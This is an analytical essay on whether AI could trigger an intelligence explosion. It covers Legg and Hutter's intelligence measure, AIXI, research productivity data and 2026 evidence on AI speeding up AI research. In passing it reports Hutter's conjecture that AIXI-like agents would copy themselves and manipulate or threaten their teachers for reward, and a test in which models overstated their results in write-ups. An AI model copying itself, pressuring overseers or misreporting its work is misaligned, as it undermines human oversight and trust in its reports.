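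The weights express Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also produces these four numbers but gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which contribute most to its score.

The measure also favours general ability. Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist that earned the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. A generalist that earned half the reward in all three would score 0.079, about 80 times as much. Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, because it could only play chess.

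They deliberately leave speed and other resources out of their definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Speed does not affect the score in their mathematics, because the agent and environment take turns, and the environment waits however long the agent thinks. An agent that needs a century to choose each action scores the same as one that makes the same choices in a second. In an environment that kept changing while the agent thought, such a delay would usually mean failure. The measure therefore cannot show that speed is unimportant, because the definition already assumes this.

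### AIXI and the ceiling

A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. It first treats every computable environment as a possible description of its world and assigns higher probabilities to simpler ones. After each observation, it revises these probabilities. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could do this, partly because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

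If there is a most intelligent agent, an intelligence explosion seems impossible. Hutter illustrates this with noughts and crosses. In a world where this was the only game, an agent that never lost could not become any more intelligent, even if computers became a billion times as fast. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every possible game would take far too much computing. Chess programs can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

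AIXI's position at the top is compatible with real machines improving endlessly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to the maximum but never reach it, so for every computable agent there is a better one. Their proof uses an agent that follows a stored list of AIXI's actions for long enough that the remaining rewards hardly matter. Such agents exist in theory, but the proof gives no way to build one, because nobody can compute the list.

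The distance between human intelligence and the upper limit of intelligence matters most. If humans were already close to the limit, machines could differ from them mainly in speed, and outsiders could understand the virtual world by watching slow-motion recordings. Hutter doubts that humans are this close but cannot rule it out. He notes that behaviour previously thought irrational often makes sense when people learn its goal, so humans may be better at achieving their goals than they seem. But people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, in ways that speed alone does not explain, and he sees no good reason for this series to stop at humans.

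Chalmers likewise thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had nearly exhausted what is possible. Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau near the human level unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems, because machines can share memories, copy themselves exactly and use more computing power. They expect diminishing returns or limits on computing to determine where progress stops. These arguments make a ceiling just above human intelligence implausible, but they don't include an estimate of how high the ceiling is.

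### When infinity comes from the scale

Hutter uses chess to show that the choice of scale can turn steady progress into a singularity. Suppose perfect play has an intelligence of 1, and the best program's intelligence, I, equals the number of years since the start. The scale 1/(1 − I) ranks programs in the same order, but on that scale the same progress grows without limit as the first year ends.

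| Time in years | Intelligence, I | 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

On the original scale, the program improves at a constant rate until it is perfect, while on the other scale its score goes to infinity after one year. The program makes the same moves in both cases. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because a program that scores 0.999 seems only slightly better than one that scores 0.998.

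That depends on what the scale is for. If 1 − I is the share of games in which the program makes a mistake, then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of games per mistake, and the step from 0.99 to 0.999 is a tenfold drop in mistakes. That drop could be decisive for someone who had to leave a program running unattended, though someone choosing an opponent for a friendly game would hardly notice it.

Ord's example of the time between an AI system's mistakes works in the same way. He compares it to a "coordinate singularity" in physics, an infinity that comes from the way physicists label points in space and time. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that different coordinates would remove it, though no choice of coordinates removes the singularity at the centre.

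Ord also explains that a change of scale does not affect whether a quantity reaches infinity on a given date, as long as the old and new measures grow without limit together. Taking a logarithm meets this condition, but converting between I and 1/(1 − I) does not, because I cannot exceed 1.

The same reasoning weakens the argument that the Legg–Hutter score rules out an explosion. The score cannot go above 1, however able the agents become, because Legg and Hutter limited the total reward to 1. Even an ability that grew without limit would fit on such a scale. For example, if ability A rose from 10 to 100 to 1,000, a score of 1 − 1/A would rise from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. Anyone who claims that intelligence has exploded, or cannot explode, therefore needs to specify something measurable that people care about, such as the problems a system can solve or the mistakes it makes.

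### A society of the most intelligent agents

In a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in score might determine who survives or controls the most resources. Hutter compares this to a winner-takes-all race decided by split seconds.

The weights in the formula make this more plausible than the sporting analogy does. An environment with a 100-bit program has a weight of about 10^−30, so an agent could go from complete failure to complete success there with hardly any change in its overall score, even if it lived in that environment. For the same reason, a higher score does not guarantee victory in any particular contest. At chess, for example, Deep Blue would beat many agents with much higher overall scores. Everitt and colleagues claim more cautiously that when two agents with significantly different scores have conflicting goals, the more intelligent one will typically succeed.

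Hutter expects competition to push insiders towards AIXI. Whatever goals they start with, those who want more computing power will tend to get more of it and spread, while the others die out. The agents would then differ from AIXI only because their computing power is limited. He suggests that researchers could study such a society mathematically before it exists. He tentatively concludes that AIXI would probably copy itself if copies served its goals, and would probably manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. It would probably not take the equivalent of drugs, because an early death would reduce its total reward.

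However, the original theory does not cover a society of AIXIs. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not computable itself, so it never considers an environment that contains another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory addresses this by letting such agents reason about one another. Hutter also assumes in his prediction that agents compete freely, and he accepts that events could develop quite differently under a single ruler or in a tightly controlled society.

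Hutter's prediction about the value of life requires only software minds that are cheap to copy, not superintelligence. An insider with a backup from yesterday could try something dangerous and risk losing only a day. Hutter argues that people value life partly because it is expensive to replace, so laws against experimenting on intelligent software might never appear. He compares this to printing, which he says reduced the value of the information in handwritten books. But printing reduced the price of a copy, and the contents mattered as much to readers as before. Similarly, cheap copying could make insiders less afraid of accidents without making each life matter less.

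### The choice of reference machine

A more basic problem is that the weights in the Legg–Hutter measure depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. A chess program could be one word long in a language with a built-in chess command, but might take pages in another. Legg and Hutter therefore measure program length on a fixed "reference machine", a theoretical computer that can run any program.

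The choice of reference machine has little effect on measures of complexity. A program that translates between two machines has a fixed length, so switching machines never adds more than that length to a description. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter admitted that switching could still change which of two agents counted as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple.

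Eight years later, Leike and Hutter proved that the effect can be as large as the scale allows. In one of their examples, the reference machine gives 99.9 percent of the weight to a single environment, where the agent's first action earns it either full reward forever or none. An agent scores above 0.999 if it makes the right choice there and below 0.001 if it makes the wrong one, regardless of its other abilities.

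Leike and Hutter also show how a bad machine can spoil AIXI. For any fixed set of rules, such as "do nothing", they can choose a machine that makes AIXI strongly suspect it will get zero reward forever if it breaks the rules. AIXI then obeys as long as it expects more than a tiny reward for doing so. Because it never breaks the rules, it never discovers that its suspicion is false. This AIXI could score close to the minimum when intelligence is measured with an ordinary machine, while an agent that does nothing could score close to the maximum when it is measured with a suitably strange one. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

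Researchers have not found a rule that separates natural machines from contrived ones, which weakens the objection that nobody would choose such contrived machines. They could require a short program for translating between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then they would have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable set of weights exists. Making AIXI explore more would help it learn that a threat is empty, but would also require it to try actions that it considered very likely to be disastrous.

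These results weaken the parts of Hutter's 2012 argument that depend on the measure. He had described the measure as objective and hoped it would clarify what an intelligence explosion is. The score has an upper limit on every reference machine, but how close humans are to that limit depends on which machine is used. The results do not affect his distinction between speed and intelligence, which does not rely on the measure.

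Genewein and colleagues discuss limiting the measure to tasks of current or future human interest, although a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's mathematical guarantees. For practical purposes, they use the score only as a loose guide and define superintelligence by comparison with people. By their definition, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and would finish at least about ten times faster. This definition therefore includes speed, which Hutter had separated from intelligence in 2012.

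## Diminishing returns to research

A society of highly intelligent machines would still need new ideas, and ideas may get harder to find as research goes on. Progress could continue for centuries with each advance taking more work than the last. Better researchers would not necessarily speed up progress, because problems might get harder as fast as the researchers improve.

Suppose 1,000 researchers can improve a technology by 10 percent a year, but once the technology is twice as good, the same growth takes 1,500. Growth then falls to 6.7 percent with 1,000 researchers, stays at 10 percent with 1,500, and rises to 13 percent with 2,000. Self-improving AI therefore accelerates only if each improvement adds more research effort than the harder problems require. In the growth models, this depends on the relative sizes of λ and β.

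### The effort behind Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with its results in several fields. The paper usually measures research output as the percentage growth of something useful, such as crop yields. For the input, it divides research spending by the average wage of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Research productivity is the output divided by the input. If it stays constant, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. The detailed figures here come from the paper's 2017 working-paper version.

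Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and found that research effort had risen 18-fold. The doubling had not sped up, so research productivity had fallen to an eighteenth of its old level, a decline of 6.8 percent a year. Other ways of dividing up the companies' budgets give an 8-fold to 26-fold fall. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

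*Must-Read*, a blog post from Equitable Growth, objects to treating exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as at the start. The next doubling adds as many transistors as all the earlier ones together, so it is not surprising that it takes about 25 times as many researchers as the first. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, saying that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

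Research productivity looks very different when progress is measured in transistors added rather than in percentage growth. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three million-fold, while research effort grew 18-fold. A researcher in 2014 therefore added roughly 160,000 times as many transistors per chip in a year as a researcher in 1971. Percentage growth is still the right measure for asking whether growth will be faster than exponential, but even by that measure the decline in productivity was slow. The number of transistors doubled 21 or 22 times, so an 18-fold rise in effort means that each doubling took only about 14 percent more researchers than the one before.

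Of the main fields Bloom and colleagues studied, chips show the weakest diminishing returns. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry doubled chip density so many times, which it could afford to do because demand for computing grew so fast.

### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Progress elsewhere was slower and needed much larger increases in effort. The last column of the table shows how much more research it takes to maintain the same growth rate after yields, productivity or transistor counts double. The crop figures include research on pests and weeds as well as on seeds.

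| Field | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity | Effort needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Fell 18-fold | 1.14 times |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | Fell 12-fold | 23 times |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | 7.3-fold | Fell 5.8-fold | 14 times |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | 2-fold | Fell 3.8-fold | 13 times |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold | Less than before |
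| US economy, since the 1930s | 23-fold | Fell 41-fold | 11 times |

Cotton is an exception only on this broad measure. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell 3.8-fold for cotton and 52-fold for corn when they counted only research on seeds.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted the new drugs that American regulators approved each year. Companies' research effort rose ninefold from 1970, while the number of approvals showed little trend. Research productivity fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving it at a fifth of its 1970 level in 2014. A count of approvals gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one, so they also estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one in 2006.

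Publications are a rough measure of research effort, because doctors may publish more of what they do. When Bloom and colleagues counted all papers on cancer, rather than only those on clinical trials, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, for a net decline of only 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006. Research in a field can become easier for a while, perhaps because of a new method.

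"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the results of research across the whole economy by productivity growth, the part of economic growth that more workers and machines do not explain. Productivity growth has slowed a little since the 1930s, although research effort has risen 23-fold. At this rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth steady. The measure of effort is crude, since it includes spending on music, books and films and leaves out research abroad, but neither problem seems large enough to produce a 41-fold fall in growth per unit of research effort.

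Research productivity is probably not falling only for existing products, because the figure for the whole economy, which should also reflect the benefits of new products, has fallen too. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the decline could still be limited to existing products if all the extra research went into improving them while a small, constant effort produced the new ones. They also mention that established companies may have moved towards defensive research, which protects their market position. Measured productivity would then fall even if good ideas were as easy to find as ever.

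*Draft for comment*, an essay on an internet forum about progress, argues that readers outside economics have misunderstood the Bloom paper, and that growth need not stagnate just because ideas are getting harder to find. Growth slows only if research effort stops rising fast enough to compensate.

### Innovation per person

An older and more pessimistic study, *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005), put the peak of innovation in the 19th century. Huebner, a physicist, took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology, divided each year's count by world population, and fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. The curve peaks in 1873. Patents granted to Americans, divided by the US population, peaked in 1916. Huebner concluded that technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95 percent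 in 2038.

Critics objected to the list of events. One, in *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Arthur Magazine, 2005, reprinted from *New Scientist*), called it arbitrary and useless as a measure of innovation. In the same article, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler suggested tracking capabilities instead, such as transport speed or the cost of computing, and noted that some had grown exponentially and others had not. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, also found the list subjective and pointed out that patents per head had climbed back to 75 percent of their peak by 1999.

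The list is less arbitrary than this suggests. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that the researcher Woodley compared Huebner's figures with other indices in 2012 and found a correlation of 0.865 with the index in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. Historians seem to agree fairly well on which events mattered. They could still share a bias, as the compilers of milestone lists may do, and a list from 2004 may leave out recent inventions whose importance was not yet clear. Huebner thought the list instead overcounted recent events, because it has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions.

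A larger problem is that Huebner divided the count by population. This measures how much the average person contributes, but a singularity depends on the total. Huebner's formula, combined with world population figures, gives about 23 events a year in 1873 and 41 in 1980. Total innovation therefore kept rising for more than a century after the supposed peak, and the falling rate per person is another sign that ideas were getting harder to find.

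Huebner's limit on technology follows from his choice of a bell curve, which always implies a limit. The bell curve fitted better than a model in which innovation per person rises exponentially forever, but he did not test a model in which innovation per person falls while technology keeps improving without limit. He also allowed that the limit might lie in the human brain rather than in technology, and named AI among the inventions that could reverse the decline in innovation per person.

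### The complexity brake

In 2011, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves used a version of the objection against Kurzweil's date. They argued that faster computers would not be enough, because a singularity also needs much better software, which would first require a scientific understanding of human thought. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* reproduces the passage that gave the argument its name. In it, Allen and Greaves argue that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories in more complicated ways. In an excerpt in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they add that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons.

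Kurzweil answered within days. In the opening of his reply, reproduced in the blog post *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near* and cited only the 2001 essay. He said he had written the book to answer exactly such criticisms, including the claims that the brain is too complicated and that software is "stuck in the mud".

The complaint was fair, but the book's proposal to get the software from ever better brain scans doesn't address part of Allen and Greaves's case. They argued that the extra data from better scanners gives scientists more to explain, so understanding may improve slowly even while measurement improves exponentially.

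AI advanced before neuroscience had produced a detailed theory of human thought. The artificial neural networks behind current systems are loosely based on the brain, with many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Engineers improved these networks mostly by trial and error. Walsh observed in 2016 that recent advances had come largely from more data and bigger networks.

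According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves thought human-level AI would need a detailed understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or software built from scratch to do the same job. AI Impacts found little support in their article for ruling these out by 2045. Building software from scratch has worked well enough that progress so far has not required a theory of the brain. The complexity brake may therefore be real in neuroscience without having held back AI. Kurzweil was right that software would keep improving, though he was largely wrong about where the improvements would come from.

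Walsh also makes a more general version of the argument that does not depend on the brain. Even if AI systems improve exponentially, the problems they must solve to improve further could get harder even faster. He mentions that some people think theoretical physics already has this problem. The success of neural networks does not undermine this version, but it only repeats the general objection that research has diminishing returns, and it is weak without measurements such as those of Bloom and colleagues.

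### Whether better AI makes AI research easier

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes that their intelligence will then grow faster and faster until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He argues that such an extraordinary event requires extraordinary evidence, and he thinks bottlenecks and physical limits make it even less likely.

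Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are near the surface and easy to catch, and later ones are deeper and warier. He argues that the growing difficulty is a feature of the pond, so it would remain if machines fished instead of people. He allows a partial exception because human researchers have more and more to learn before they can add anything new, and machines are much better at storing knowledge. Bloom and colleagues cite evidence that inventors now file their first patents later in life and work in larger teams. Some of the measured decline may therefore come from human limits that machines would not share.

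The fishing argument shows that returns to research diminish, which many defenders of an intelligence explosion accept. It does not settle whether the rate of discovery falls, because research effort can grow too. Thorstad himself grants that diminishing returns may be no great obstacle to moving "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", but he thinks they become severe when small losses compound over many rounds of self-improvement.

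He applies the figures for Moore's law to an argument in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's account, the rate at which intelligence rises equals the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. Bostrom imagines that machine intelligence has doubled every 18 months under roughly constant human effort, which would mean that each unit became easier to add as intelligence rose. Once the machine's own intelligence supplied the effort, growth would be hyperbolic.

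Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, since the chip industry increased it 18-fold. This is correct but changes little on its own. With constant effort, Bostrom's model has a growth exponent of 2. If intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors on a chip, the 18-fold rise lowers the exponent only to about 1.8, still well above the threshold for infinite growth. The effect is small because Bostrom defined recalcitrance per unit of intelligence rather than per doubling, and although each doubling took more researchers, each added transistor took far fewer.

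Thorstad's better reply is that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware improves. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

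These results depend partly on the choice of scale, especially for chess ratings. But suppose that each doubling of computing power adds only one unit to a machine's intelligence, and that research effort is proportional to intelligence. A machine that goes from 10 units to 11 then supplies 10 percent more effort, but the chip industry needed about 14 percent more for each doubling. Each later gain is smaller in percentage terms, so progress slows.

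If the extra computing power instead runs more copies of the same machine, a doubling supplies twice as many researchers, far more than the extra 14 percent, even if none of them is more intelligent. Thorstad's argument about slow gains in intelligence does not address this possibility. But Ord's doubts about large numbers of weak researchers still apply, and experiments still require computing power.

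Others doubt that intelligence helps much with designing intelligence. Thorstad points out that many people in Alan Turing's day were probably more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer. Walsh similarly distinguishes doing a task well from learning to do it better. Neural networks that got very good at recognising speech did not improve the method that trained them, and people who learn chess do not become better learners in general.

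That was a strong point in 2016, when AI systems recognised speech and images. It is weaker for systems that write programs, because much of the work of improving AI is writing and testing programs. An AI system can do this with the skills of an AI engineer, without insight into its own mind. For the same reason, Walsh's objection that human intelligence is not a special tipping point on the scale from cockroach to genius matters less than it seems. A machine only has to be good enough to do the research, and it may reach that level while remaining worse than people at other things.

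Walsh also warns that exponential progress is not enough to solve some problems. If a computer can check every possible order of visiting 20 cities, one a million times as fast could handle only 24 cities, because the number of orders grows so quickly. Walsh recognises that this is a worst case and that AI systems usually rely on shortcuts that give good answers without checking everything. Nobody has shown that such shortcuts are unavailable for improving AI. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but thought people might have to go through the painful work of programming much of that intelligence themselves.

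In an example reported by Gwern, the writer Ramez Naam assumes that the work needed to design a mind is proportional to the square of its intelligence. He concludes that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

Naam's figure of 70 percent doesn't fit the start of his example. If a team with an intelligence of 1 can build a machine with an intelligence of 2, that machine can do twice as much work in the same time, enough to build one with an intelligence of 2.8. Later machines would reach 3.4, then 3.7, and never pass 4. Naam is therefore right that there would be no runaway, even though the first successor would be an improvement. If each machine could start from the existing design and only had to improve it, intelligence would rise forever at a constant rate, because a machine with twice the intelligence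 would work twice as fast but need to do twice as much work to add the next unit. These results assume that the work rises with the square of intelligence, which is a guess. If the work rose only in proportion to intelligence, growth would be exponential.

### What AI labour could and could not supply

Moore's law supports both sides of the debate. It shows that research productivity can fall for decades without slowing growth, but only if research effort keeps rising. Chip companies could keep increasing their effort because their market was growing and they could hire from the rest of the economy. The world as a whole has no outside supply of workers, so if population stops growing, research effort can rise only until everyone able and willing to do research is doing it. Bloom and colleagues suggest that a slower rise in effort may have contributed to the recent slowdown in productivity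 growth.

AI could remove that limit. Suppose that AI systems could do everything human researchers do, and that the world spent a constant amount each year on chips to run them. Computing power per dollar is growing by 49 percent a year, according to recent figures from Epoch AI, so research effort would eventually grow at that rate too. Research effort in the United States has grown by about 4 percent a year since the 1930s. If ideas kept getting harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues found for the whole economy, productivity would rise by about 12 percent a year, compared with the historical average of about 1.5 percent.

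That would transform the world within a couple of decades, but it would be plain exponential growth. The growth rate would rise only if the AI researchers also made chips or software improve faster than before. That looks difficult based on the economy-wide figures, where each doubling of productivity takes 11 times the effort, but much easier based on the figures for chips. The general claim that "ideas get harder to find" hides this difference, which matters because an explosion that began in computing would start in the field where diminishing returns have been mildest.

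However, the 18-fold rise in effort was a rise in spending, which also paid for laboratories, materials and test equipment. AI labour replaces only the part spent on thinking, programming and planning. Someone still has to build and test the machines that print smaller circuits. Similarly, a new variety of corn has to grow before anyone can measure its yield, and doctors who want to know how many patients survive for five years have to wait five years, unless they find an earlier sign that predicts the result.

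If a drug took three years to design and seven to test, a machine that designed it instantly would cut the total from ten years to seven. More AI researchers could still produce more drugs per year by running many projects in parallel, if there were enough clinics and patients. Parallel work helps much less when each project must build on the last one's result, as each generation of AI systems does.

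## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so researchers can measure a feedback loop that Good and Solomonoff could only speculate about. The measurements are easy to misread because they cover three different things: how capable the models are, how much of the research they do, and whether AI is improving faster than before. A model could prove famous theorems without helping anyone build a better model. It could write nearly all of a company's code without speeding up the company's progress, if writing code wasn't the main obstacle. Progress could also speed up just because the company bought more chips.

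### What the models can do

The clearest gains in capability are in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to a Live Science report that month, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If every agent worked the whole time, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working full time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method behind the proof after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen.

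More results followed within weeks. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists many of them with their dates. In October, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, down from a record of about 2.37. Anthropic's model Claude had improved a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, in August, and in November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the hypothesis itself. The same week, Anthropic and OpenAI posted separate proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, five hours apart. In early December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

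Models also improved quickly at unfamiliar puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like worlds whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every world, but the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. The gap of almost 30 points came from the software around the model, but even the lower score is far above what the leading models scored in March.

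None of this directly shows that AI research has become faster. Matrix multiplication is the basic operation in neural networks, but the new exponent describes how the number of operations grows for extremely large matrices, and does not by itself make today's chips faster. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof step by step, whereas testing an idea for training a better model usually requires training one.

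### How much of the work AI does

At Google DeepMind, AI made 91.3 percent of the code changes as of September 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. But only 11.9 percent of merge requests, the sets of changes that programmers submit to shared code, needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1 percent, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts.

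The 88 percent is a rough measure of human work. An engineer who sends three short corrections in five minutes counts the same as one who spends a day rewriting a module. The figure also leaves out work that never becomes a merge request, such as deciding which project to start.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

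Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks, which range from choosing projects to reporting results. The agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a very small share of their output. This share understates any planning they do because OpenAI measured the amount of text they produced, and a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence while the code for a project can take thousands of lines.

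Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

### Tests of open-ended research

A direct test is to give AI a research problem that people have already solved and compare the results. Epoch AI did this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), which asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are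 weaker evidence about AI's ability to invent.

This is good evidence that those two models could not replace the inventors of that method. It is weaker evidence about AI research in general, because a single method may be unusually hard to find. Companies can also use AI differently, with a researcher choosing the idea and agents testing it.

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the answers could not have been learned in training, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

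Researchers know the subject of their own paper far better than an overworked peer reviewer does, though they may also prefer their own way of answering the question. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. It is more useful to know that the agents succeeded at the engineering and then failed at the research. A related post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that the usual benchmarks don't detect this failure because they contain only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

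The tests fit the companies' own figures, in which agents write the code and people choose the direction. They suggest that in mid-2026, using AI to improve AI still depended on human judgement. The speed-up could nonetheless be large, since engineering used to take up much of a researcher's time.

### Whether progress has become faster

Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. Decrypt reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Argon model scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

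In an interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

Both statements could be true. A company needs more research effort each year just to keep its old pace, and AI may be supplying the increase, which would once have required new staff. AI would then be a major factor in the gains even though progress had not accelerated. The pace may also have risen since Google measured it. Neither statement comes from a neutral party. A company has commercial reasons to praise its own AI, and reporting rapid acceleration in a safety report could bring demands for stricter safeguards.

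The best evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, because outsiders examined its internal data. From August to October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed records of benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

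The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures from the assessment:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
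| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two reasons why the figure for all developers is lower than the figure for Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

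According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores from unreleased internal models make it harder to believe that capability jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. Few people expected a result this high. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that progress would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

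AI progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an earlier measure, found that the length of tasks models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster pace to companies spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. If that is right, growth should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing and spending on it can no longer rise so quickly.

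Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training computing does not explain the acceleration. They think other factors mattered more in late 2025, but tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. By that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

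Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, when news of fast progress might please investors. However, METR took no payment, and Anthropic's own public estimate was lower.

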